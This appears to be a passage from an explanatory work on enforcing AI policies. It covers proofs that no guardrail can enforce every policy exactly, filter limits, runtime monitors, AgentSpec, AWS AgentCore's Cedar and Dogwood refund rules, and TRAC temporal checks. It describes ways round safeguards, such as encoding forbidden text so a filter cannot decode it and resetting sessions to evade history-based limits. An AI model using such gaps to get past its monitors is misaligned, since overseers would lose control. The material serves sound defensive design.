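All of these experiments scored text written while the prompt, vector or patch was active, so they did not test whether the model had lost an ability. A model that never mentions apple trees under a steering vector may still know how to prune one, and an investigator could find out by removing the vector and asking. A prompt, vector or prefix leaves the original weights unchanged, so removing it should restore the original behaviour, as OpenAI implied of the goblins.

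Fine-tuning changes the weights, but that doesn't guarantee that an ability is removed either. Heyman and Vandeputte note that fine-tuning a model for an ordinary task can accidentally override the safeguards from its earlier training. If a little unrelated training is enough to bring a forbidden behaviour back, the earlier training probably suppressed the ability without erasing it. A proper test would therefore try to recover the ability, through determined questioning and further training, and measure how much effort that takes.

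Hidden tendencies are harder still, because a model may show them only in situations that a test doesn't include. Arif and colleagues came closest to measuring one. They counted gendered words and also compared the probabilities that the model gave to female and male words as its next word. On Vicuna-13B, the patch reduced the share of sentences with gendered words from 33% to zero, but the model kept nearly all of its preference between female and male words. The gap between their probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.45 to 0.43, compared with 0.14 in the safer model. A model that gave "he" 71.5% of the probability and "she" 28.5% would have a gap of 0.43.

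## A proof that some policies cannot be enforced exactly

Every guardrail tested so far lets some violations through, blocks some permitted content, or does both. Better engineering has reduced these mistakes, but Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that for some policies it cannot eliminate them, however much computing the guardrail uses. Their theorem also gives a test for identifying these policies.

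### Policies and guards

In the theorem, a policy is a set of forbidden outputs, where an output is any finite string of characters. Every string is either forbidden or permitted, so the theorem doesn't cover the problem of vague rules, such as the shop's ban on legal advice. It covers the difficulty that can remain after a policy has been defined precisely.

A guard is a program that takes a prompt and an output and always finishes with a verdict, either "block" or "pass". It may itself be a language model. Amer and colleagues define three properties a guard can have:

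- A **sound** guard blocks every forbidden output, so it has no false negatives.
- A **permissive** guard passes every permitted output, so it has no false positives.
- An **exact** guard is both sound and permissive.

It is hard to build a guard that is both sound and permissive. Either property alone is easy to achieve, since a guard that blocks everything is sound and one that passes everything is permissive.

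A policy is decidable if some program can correctly determine, for every string and in finite time, whether the string is forbidden. The program may use as much time and memory as it needs. The theorem is that if a model can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

### The proof

One direction is short. If a program decides the policy, the guard can run that program on each output and block the forbidden ones.

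For the other direction, suppose that someone has an exact guard. They can use it to decide whether any string w is forbidden:

1. Run the model on every combination of prompt and random choices, in a fixed order, until it outputs w. The model can produce every string, so this search eventually ends.
2. Give the guard w, together with the prompt that produced it.
3. Read the verdict. Because the guard is exact, it blocks w if w is forbidden and passes it otherwise.

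These steps make up a program that uses an exact guard to decide the policy, so an undecidable policy can't have an exact guard. The search in step 1 is needed because a guard's verdict may depend on the prompt, and an exact guard only has to be right about outputs the model can give to that prompt.

A similar argument shows that every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, say 5,000, a program could store those outputs and reverse the guard's verdict on each. The corrected program would decide the policy, which is impossible. Nobody needs to know which outputs to store, because the proof only requires that such a program exists. A sound guard errs only by blocking permitted outputs, so it must block infinitely many of them. A permissive guard likewise passes infinitely many forbidden outputs.

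Adding randomness to the guard doesn't help. Amer and colleagues show that any randomized guard is wrong at least half the time on some output.

### A banned phrase and a deleted file

Suppose a policy forbids any output containing a phrase from a fixed list. A program can check for every phrase in one left-to-right pass over the output, so the policy is decidable and an exact guard exists. The same is true of some rules about context, such as forbidding a word unless a particular second word immediately follows it.

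Suppose the policy is "never output a program that would delete a file when run". Whether a program complies is undecidable because of the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could always decide this for any program running on its own text. A programmer could then write a program D that uses H to predict whether the program it receives will stop when run on its own text. D runs forever if H predicts that the program will stop, and stops otherwise. When D receives its own text, H's prediction about D is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

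To connect this to deleted files, we can take any program e and write a new program that first runs e on e's own text, without touching any files, and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file only if e stops. A guard that could judge all such programs correctly would therefore solve the halting problem. The argument requires only that the model can write each of these programs, not that it can produce every string.

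Running a program first would reveal some violations, such as a file deleted after an hour, but it can't confirm that every safe program is safe. A program that has run for a year without deleting a file may still delete one the next day.

An operator can make the policy decidable by changing it. For example, a guard can enforce "Never output a program that would delete a file within its first million steps" by running the program for a million steps and checking whether it deletes a file, but this policy permits a program that deletes a file later. The operator can also accept only programs whose running time has a limit that software can calculate from their text, but this excludes some useful programs.

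Whether a program can decide a policy about truth also depends on the policy's scope. Amer and colleagues use Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that no program can decide a policy that forbids exactly the false sentences of ordinary arithmetic. But a program can decide the policy if the sentences involve only addition.

Further training doesn't avoid the problem either. Amer and colleagues prove that if no program can list all the permitted outputs, a model that produces only permitted outputs must leave out infinitely many of them. Under the policy about deleted files, for example, if a model never wrote a file-deleting program, there would also be infinitely many harmless programs it couldn't write, even with no guard around it. This limit therefore gives no reason to prefer white-box methods to black-box ones.

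### Limited length and limited time

Real models have a maximum output length, so they can produce only finitely many outputs. An exact guard therefore exists for any policy, because a program could in principle store the right verdict for each output in a table. That table could be too large to build. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^2,500 possible 500-token outputs, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms.

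The theorem doesn't rule out a much smaller exact guard for a particular policy. But no general method can take a maximum length and construct the exact guard for an undecidable policy, because such a method would make it possible to decide the policy for strings of every length. Short programs can also be very hard to judge. A program of a few lines can search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and delete a file if it finds one. To judge this program correctly, a guard has to be right about Goldbach's conjecture, a mathematical problem that dates from 1742.

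A guard also has to work quickly because someone is waiting. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computing to solve, even with many processors working at once. The model has time to recover what a puzzle hides, but the filter doesn't. The proof also assumes that there are many different innocent prompts, and it uses a model built to solve such puzzles and follow the result. Ball and colleagues accept that this model's behaviour may seem contrived.

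The theorem shows only that some models defeat fast filters. The earlier version of the paper concludes that nobody can achieve safety with filters that lack access to a model's internals, which goes too far for an operator with one particular model. That conclusion is more relevant to a regulator who wants a single fast filter to work on every model, including untrusted ones. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the later conference version, concludes more usefully that a filter outside the model can't be guaranteed to work if it uses far less computing than the model.

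Most of Anthropic's savings on its classifiers came from using less computing to check each exchange, and this result applies to savings of that kind. The theorem doesn't cover Anthropic's activation probe, because the probe reads the results of the governed model's own computation. That is a good reason to expect some advantage from access to the model's internals, though it doesn't prove that a probe would catch what an outside filter misses.

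Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that check a model's answers, and it holds even if the filter uses more computing than the model. It assumes a kind of harm that neither the model nor the filter can measure directly. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients. They construct the measure of harm along with the model, so the proof shows that such a case can exist but not how common it is. The theorem doesn't apply where harm is easy to recognise, as with a card number in a shop assistant's reply.

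The assumption about puzzles is less certain than it was in 2025. The original time-lock puzzle relies on the mathematics of RSA, a widely used encryption method. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the original puzzle is affected. But Ball and colleagues also cite newer puzzles based on a different problem, Learning With Errors, which may resist quantum computers. If those puzzles are secure, the theorem would still hold even if RSA were broken.

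### When the meaning depends on the reader

In *Position*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) distinguish rules about a text's form, such as a ban on certain words, from rules about its meaning, such as a ban on instructions for causing harm. They had already used the undecidability of program behaviour to argue that no filter can reliably enforce every rule about meaning. They recognised that this argument doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, and added a second one for outputs of limited length.

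The second argument assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible way a user specifies, and that the user may know how to reverse the rewriting while the filter doesn't know which one was used. It also assumes that a rewritten text counts as forbidden if the original was forbidden and the recipient can recover it. Any text could then be a reversible rewriting of a forbidden one, so the filter can never be certain that a text is innocent. The only consistent policies are therefore to permit everything or to forbid everything.

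This strong conclusion depends on a demanding standard of certainty. A polite paragraph about refunds could in principle be a disguised recipe, but only if someone had chosen a way to rewrite one as the other. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers usually don't know which outputs a filter permits, and that existing models may not be able to perform every rewriting. The proof that a filter can't guarantee what a reader will get from a text is therefore not evidence that filters often fail.

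It also doesn't contradict the existence of exact guards for short outputs. Amer and colleagues explain that their policy is a fixed set of strings, whereas the policy in Glukhov's argument changes with what the reader can decode. They treat readers separately, and prove that no algorithm can decide for every message whether it will lead a reader to a harmful action, if the reader can carry out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No person can do this, and Amer and colleagues stress that they haven't proved a theorem about persuasion.

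Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, makes the much broader claim that, for any policy, some hostile prompts will get past the guardrails. The exact guard for banned phrases is a counterexample if the policy covers only those phrases. The proof adapts Gödel's theorem to show that a checker can't verify every true statement about forbidden prompts. However, the statement it uses is about how long a program must be to print a given prompt. A guard can block a prompt without working out that length, so the broader claim doesn't follow. Vassilev's practical advice to keep looking for new attacks and updating the rules is still sound.

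### Stopping an action instead of predicting it

A guard has to evaluate a program before it runs. Amer and colleagues also study monitors, which track a program's actions as it runs and can stop it before its next action. A policy for a monitor is a set of forbidden sequences of actions. If a sequence is forbidden, so is every longer sequence that begins with it.

They prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if a program can decide which finite sequences are forbidden. The proof resembles the one for guards. If the sequences are decidable, the monitor checks before each action whether the resulting sequence would be forbidden and, if so, stops the monitored program. Conversely, given an exact monitor, a program can decide whether any sequence is forbidden by checking the monitor's verdict at each step.

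This makes the policy about deleted files easy to enforce. The monitor stops the program when it is about to delete a file, and otherwise lets it keep running. The halting problem no longer matters, because the monitor never has to predict what the program will do later.

The same method works for rules about combinations of actions. A company might forbid an agent from sending e-mail outside the company after opening a customer's record. The monitor only has to track whether the agent has opened a record and check where each e-mail is going.

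The guarantee requires a complete list of the harmful actions and a monitor that can observe and stop every action. It also covers only the actions themselves. If a rule forbids e-mailing a program that would delete a file, the monitor has to determine what the attachment would do before the e-mail goes out, so the policy is again undecidable. A second monitor on the recipient's computer could still stop the deletion.

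A monitor that can only stop a program also can't enforce a duty to act. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theory of runtime checks for agents, traces this limit to work by Schneider in 2000. For example, the shop might require its assistant to answer every complaint eventually. However long a customer has waited, an answer could still come, so stopping the assistant would never prevent a violation. A two-day deadline would fix the time at which the rule is broken, but stopping the assistant then would not produce an answer. Later researchers studied monitors that can also insert or suppress actions, and these can enforce more kinds of rules.

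*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing rules, finds that monitors for working agents offer the best combination of practicality and demonstrated safety improvements, but also that their guarantees cover only one or a few steps ahead.

### Writing a policy as a tolerated error rate

A guard that makes infinitely many mistakes can still be right about nearly all the replies it checks in practice. Suppose that 20,000 different replies account for 99.9% of what a shop's assistant sends. If staff labelled all of them, a guard that passed only the permitted ones would never pass a forbidden reply and would wrongly block at most 0.1% of replies. Amer and colleagues prove that for any policy, any fixed pattern of use and any target rate above zero, there is a finite list that lets a guard block every forbidden reply and keep wrongful blocks within the target.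 For a model that words every answer differently, the list could be far too long to write.

Accuracy in ordinary use says little about attackers, who look for the outputs that a guard gets wrong. If α is the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the smallest loss this causes, the average loss per use is at least

α · σ · λ.

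If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, one attack in 50 succeeds, and each success costs at least £1 million, the average loss is at least £2 per use. This is true no matter how rarely the guard makes a mistake with ordinary customers.

Amer and colleagues therefore advise against writing "the system must never output X" when X is defined by meaning or effect. They recommend stating a tolerated error rate for a particular pattern of use and a particular adversary, and naming who reviews the mistakes. A company whose assistant writes office scripts might adopt this policy:

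> For ordinary staff requests, at most one script in 10,000 may delete a file the user did not ask to delete. A skilled tester with 40 hours and no access to the guard's code should not be able to get such a script past the guard. The guard may wrongly block at most one safe script in 200. The security team reviews every reported mistake.

This is more useful than "never" because someone can test whether the system meets it and find that it doesn't. It also makes the company state how many safe scripts it is willing to lose, which a ban leaves out.

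One objection to a tolerated rate is that it permits some harm. If one script in 10,000 may delete a file, a company that produces a million scripts could lose files 100 times and still comply. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly argues that safety research has to limit the worst outcomes, and that the 0.1% of cases where a system fails are more informative than a score of 99.9%. An average rate does not show whether one of those 100 scripts deleted a hospital's records.

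Amer and colleagues reply that blocking more can be harmful too, because a guard may withhold a warning or a remedy. If the shop's assistant could send only approved replies, it might be unable to tell the customer with the smashed lamp not to plug it in. This is a fair reason to count wrongly blocked outputs as a possible danger. It doesn't show that blocking too much is as dangerous as blocking too little, and for instructions on making a nerve agent it clearly isn't. Amer and colleagues claim only that both dangers need examining.

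A better answer to the objection is that the theorem doesn't force anyone to tolerate missed violations. An operator can set the tolerated rate of false negatives to zero by choosing a sound guard, and accept that it will block many permitted outputs. If the harm comes from an action, a monitor may be able to prevent it without blocking those outputs. The company with the office scripts could run them under a monitor that requires the user to confirm any deletion, so it wouldn't need to tolerate any unwanted deletions.

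When neither option is practical, the policy should set the rate according to how bad the harm is, because writing "never" instead doesn't make the guard more accurate. Someone should still investigate each violation as a failure. Some rates are also too low to test in practice. In the earlier example, confirming an error rate below one in a thousand took about 3,000 labelled replies, so confirming that a guard misses fewer than one violation in a million would take about three million test violations that represent real ones. An operator who needs that level of safety can't confirm it by sampling, and should either narrow what the system may output until a sound guard is practical or not offer the service.

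## Rules on what an AI agent may do

Exact monitors are practical for many agents, because the program that carries out an agent's tool calls can check each one first.

A tool call is also easier to check than a reply. It has a name, such as "refund", and labelled arguments, such as an order number and an amount. If the customer has signed in, the shop also knows who is making the request. A program can check these directly against a rule, whereas an output check has to interpret sentences such as "I'll see that you get your money back".

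Some parts of an agent's tool call are more trustworthy than others. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the caller's details come from a sign-in token that the model can't alter. But the model writes the call's arguments, so they may be wrong or invented.

### AgentSpec's triggers, checks and responses

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing rules about an agent's actions. Each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and a response. In the paper's example, before an assistant transfers money, software checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Software can also respond by stopping the agent, carrying out a different action, or telling the model which rule it was about to break so that it can plan again.

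The researchers wrote rules for an agent that runs code, an agent that controls a robot arm, and a self-driving system. They gave the code agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. It tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The paper reports that AgentSpec stopped more than 90% of unsafe runs. The counts match that figure if we exclude two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested fault. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364 programs, or 91%.

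The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs, as a user would, and let 58 run because they were harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. Most of the programs that the rules missed had side-channel flaws, which leak secrets indirectly, for example through how long a program takes to run. The rules flagged only 3 of the 25 programs in this category.

With the rules, the robot agent carried out none of the hazardous tasks, whereas without them it had carried out up to 79% of those in a category. It also completed about 7% fewer safe tasks (54.3% instead of 58.6%). One reason may be rules like the one on pouring, which lets the robot pour only onto things listed as safe to get wet, such as houseplants. This protects a laptop, but it also blocks any harmless target that nobody thought to list. The self-driving system obeyed the rules in all eight scenarios, but eight is too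 few to show much about driving in general.

Checking the conditions took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent, whose complete runs averaged 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, whose complete runs averaged 9.8 seconds. Even a hundred checks in one run of the code agent would add less than 0.3 seconds. The delay is much longer when enforcing a rule means asking a person or calling a model again.

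Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, did less well. They caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot, Wang and colleagues report 96% precision and 71% recall, so the rules missed 29% of the hazards. (The paper also gives the 96% as the share of hazards stopped, which can't be right if recall was 71%.) One of o1's rules banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

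### A gateway between the agent and its tools

AWS sells a similar control as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. The control left preview in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway checks each of the agent's tool calls against the customer's rules before the tool receives it. An agent that can reach a tool by another route avoids the check, so the customer has to send all tool calls through the gateway.

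The rules use Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for specifying who may do what. The gateway denies every call unless a "permit" rule matches it, and any matching "forbid" rule overrides the permission. The order of the rules makes no difference, and a plain Cedar rule considers only the current call, so identical calls get identical decisions. When the gateway lists tools for the agent, it can leave out those that the rules would always deny.

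Software can translate Cedar rules into mathematical formulas and check them for mistakes before anyone uses them. It can find a rule that never permits anything because it applies only to customers who are both Gold and Platinum members. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In an AWS example, a bulk discount excludes limited-edition products, and an edit narrows that exclusion to orders of more than 200 items. The analysis reports that the new policy is more permissive, although the added condition looks stricter. The new policy permits a discount on 73 limited-edition items, which the old one would have blocked. This analysis is an advantage over a checker such as gpt-oss-safeguard, where an operator can discover the effect of an edit only by testing examples.

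The analysis can't establish that a rule matches its author's intention. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the requirement that refunds be "$500 or less", but its rule permits only amounts below 500, so the gateway would reject a refund of exactly $500. The rule doesn't contradict itself, and only someone who compares it with the requirement will notice the mistake.

### One refund policy in full

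Suppose a shop lets its assistant pay a refund if the amount is at most $100, the customer owns the order, and nobody has refunded the order before. The amount is easy to check because it is an argument of the call. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that a plain rule can refer to the caller, the tool, the gateway and the call's input. The other two conditions are harder to check because such a rule can't query the shop's order database.

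The shop can get around this by making the agent look up the order first. A rule can then use the lookup's result, which comes from the database, not the model. This requires a temporal policy, one that depends on earlier actions in the same session. AWS added these in 2026 with Dogwood, an extension of Cedar. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* now presents Dogwood as the language for all AgentCore policies, though existing Cedar rules still work.

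With names shortened and some required details left out, the main rule might look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == "refund", resource)
when {
  input.amount <= 100 &&
  input.customer == principal.id
}
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h "look_up_order"::response {
    output.order: input.order,
    output.customer: input.customer,
    output.refunded: false
  }
};
```

The first block limits the amount and requires the customer number in the call to match the person who signed in. The second requires a lookup within the past hour that returned the same order, the same customer number and no earlier refund. Together they check that the order belongs to the signed-in person, without relying on the model to confirm it.

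After the agent pays a refund, the earlier lookup in the session's history still shows the order as not refunded, so the shop needs another rule. This rule forbids a refund if the session contains an earlier refund request for that order from the past 24 hours. The shop also needs a rule that permits lookups.

Suppose customer 17 signs in to complain about order 5501, an $80 lamp. The table shows how the gateway would treat this call and several others.

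| Call | What the check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Look up order 5501 | Lookups are permitted | Allowed; the database returns customer 17, not refunded |
| Refund $80 on order 5501 to customer 17 | All conditions hold | Allowed |
| Refund $80 on order 5501 again | Second request for this order | Denied |
| Look up order 5502, then refund $240 | Amount is over $100 | Refund denied |
| Look up order 6003, then refund $60 to customer 17 | The database returns customer 42 | Refund denied |
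| Refund $30 on order 5504 | No lookup in the session | Denied |

The rule against a second refund counts requests because a rule that counted completed refunds would allow two simultaneous refunds for the lamp. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent sends three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 limit. None has finished when the gateway checks the others, so a rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, while a rule that adds up requests blocks the third. However, if the payment system fails after the gateway has approved a refund, a rule that counts requests will also block a legitimate retry.

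Even this wording doesn't guarantee one refund per order. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can use at most 24 hours of history from a single session, and the caller supplies the number that identifies the session. The caller can reset the count by starting a new session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that such a limit is therefore not a security control against a determined caller.

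The lookup closes most of this gap, since the shop's database still has a record of last month's refund. But if the customer has two chats open, the agent in each could look up the order before either refund goes through. To prevent this, the refund tool has to mark the order as refunded and pay the money in a single step that the database will not perform twice. The gateway can enforce the first two conditions, but the shop should enforce the third inside the tool.

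Temporal rules are also somewhat harder to maintain than plain Cedar rules. When an operator adds or updates one, AWS ends the sessions in progress, and the agent has to start again with an empty history. InfoQ reports that Cedar's mathematical analysis doesn't support temporal conditions, and that they can take longer to evaluate as the history grows. An operator should therefore keep the $100 limit as a separate plain rule if possible, and use history only where the policy requires it.

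### A permitted refund for a false reason

Suppose the lamp arrived intact but the customer says it was smashed. The agent looks up the order and requests an $80 refund. The amount is within the limit, the customer owns the order, and the order hasn't been refunded before, so the gateway allows the call.

Adding a "reason" argument wouldn't help, because the model would fill it in with the customer's story. The shop could require a photograph, but then a person or a model would have to judge whether it showed a broken lamp. AgentCore's rules can already use some judgments like this. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that a policy can use the results of classifiers for harmful content, sensitive information and prompt injection (text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions). The gateway compares a classifier's score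 with a threshold exactly, but the score can be wrong.

The agent can make the same mistake even when the customer is honest. If a customer asks only how refunds work, the agent might misread the question and issue one. The rules don't detect this mistake, but they limit its cost to $100 per order. For many shops, that limit is more useful than another check on whether customers are telling the truth.

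### Rules about the order of events

AgentCore's history consists of tool calls, but some rules concern what an agent says. A company may require its assistant to greet each customer and give an identification number before discussing anything else. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents TRAC, a method that checks such rules using only a model's inputs and outputs. A labeller, which can be a language model, identifies the events at each step, and ordinary software checks their order.

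TRAC's rules use linear temporal logic, a standard notation for statements about sequences. It adds a few symbols to ordinary logic, including □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". The rule that every valid invoice must eventually be paid becomes

□(invoice → ◇paid),

where the arrow means "if the first is true, so is the second". After each step, the software rewrites the rule to show what the rest of the sequence still has to satisfy (∧ means "and").

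| Event at this step | What remains of the rule |
|---|---|
| Greeting | □(invoice → ◇paid) |
| Invoice arrives | ◇paid ∧ □(invoice → ◇paid) |
| Company pays it | □(invoice → ◇paid) |

If what remains of the rule becomes "false", the agent has broken the rule and no later event can change that. If it becomes "true", the agent has satisfied the rule for good. Otherwise the verdict is still open. The verdict on the invoice rule always stays open, because a payment could still arrive. A rule against shipping goods before payment becomes "false" as soon as the agent does so.

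Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's verdicts of "violated" and "satisfied" are correct if the labeller never makes a mistake. In tests, six language models labelled events with 98% to 99% accuracy in a simulated science laboratory and 87% to 99% in a cooking game, but only 77% to 79% in a puzzle about delivering packages by truck. Alamdari and colleagues call the models highly effective labellers, which is too generous for their results on the delivery puzzle. If a verdict depends on two events and the errors are independent, a labeller with 78% accuracy gets both events right only about 61% of the time, compared with 96% for a labeller with 98% accuracy.

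TRAC, using a small model as its labeller, was still better at finding violations than much larger models that judged the whole record directly. In the tests, agents carried out tasks in these three settings under rules such as "examine an item immediately after taking it". Giving the larger models the correct events at each step didn't reliably help, which suggests that they mainly struggled to keep track of the order of events. The comparison slightly favours TRAC because the reference answers were TRAC's own output given perfect labels, so only labelling errors could lower its score.

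A separate test with invented events supports the same explanation. Models had to decide whether one event occurred and another followed later. Smaller models began to fail when the two were about ten steps apart, and their accuracy fell almost to chance as the gap grew. The strongest models handled this simple rule well but became less accurate over long gaps when the rule had many branches. None of the models could use outside tools. A model that could write a short program to search the record would probably do much better, but it would then divide the work much as TRAC does.

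### Predicting a breach before it happens

Alamdari and colleagues also tried to prevent violations. Their software has the model generate several possible continuations, looks up to three steps ahead, and estimates the chance that the agent will break a rule. If the chance is above a threshold, it intervenes in one of three ways:

- It generates five possible next actions and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
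- It adds what remains of the rule to the prompt and tells the model to check that it complies.
- It lets a copy of the model choose the next action, with instructions to follow the rules and no instructions about the task.

The researchers ran each method 40 times in each setting. For every model in every setting, at least one method reduced the rate of violations, and the agents did roughly as well at their tasks as before. However, an operator would have to find out which method suits a particular agent, and the best of three methods will look good partly by chance. The researchers also chose models that were weak enough to break rules fairly often, so the methods might help a stronger model less. Even without an intervention, the agents received the rules at every step and still broke some of them, which is further evidence that a prompt alone is not enough.

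Predicting an agent's next steps takes far more computing than checking a call. Ten continuations of three steps each would require 30 extra model outputs before a single action. For forbidden calls, most of this computing is wasted, since a gateway can deny a call when the agent makes it. Prediction is more useful for duties, which a monitor can't enforce just by stopping the agent. For example, one rule in the science laboratory requires the agent to look around immediately after it enters a room, and a well-timed reminder might make it do so.

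### Turning events into calls

The same temporal rule can be exact in one system and unreliable in another, depending on how the software learns what has happened. If a payment tool returns "paid", a line of code can record the event with no labelling error, but if a language model has to infer the payment from a conversation, the verdict may be wrong because the model misread the text. An organisation can enforce more of its policy exactly by turning important events into tool calls. For example, a manager could approve a large refund by pressing a button that creates a record, instead of typing "fine by me" into the chat.

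A gateway that checks tool calls can't prevent harm that an agent does with words alone. Alamdari and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which Air Canada was held responsible for false statements by its chatbot. A chatbot can mislead a customer without calling any tool, so the gateway would have nothing to check. The company would need to check the chatbot's output instead, and output checks make errors.

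Rules on single calls also cannot ensure that an agent uses its permissions fairly. The shop's assistant might pay refunds to customers who complain angrily and refuse polite customers with equally good claims. Each payment would satisfy the policy, and a refusal involves no call for the rules to check. Someone would have to compare many conversations to notice the pattern and then judge which claims deserved a refund, because the call records don't show this.
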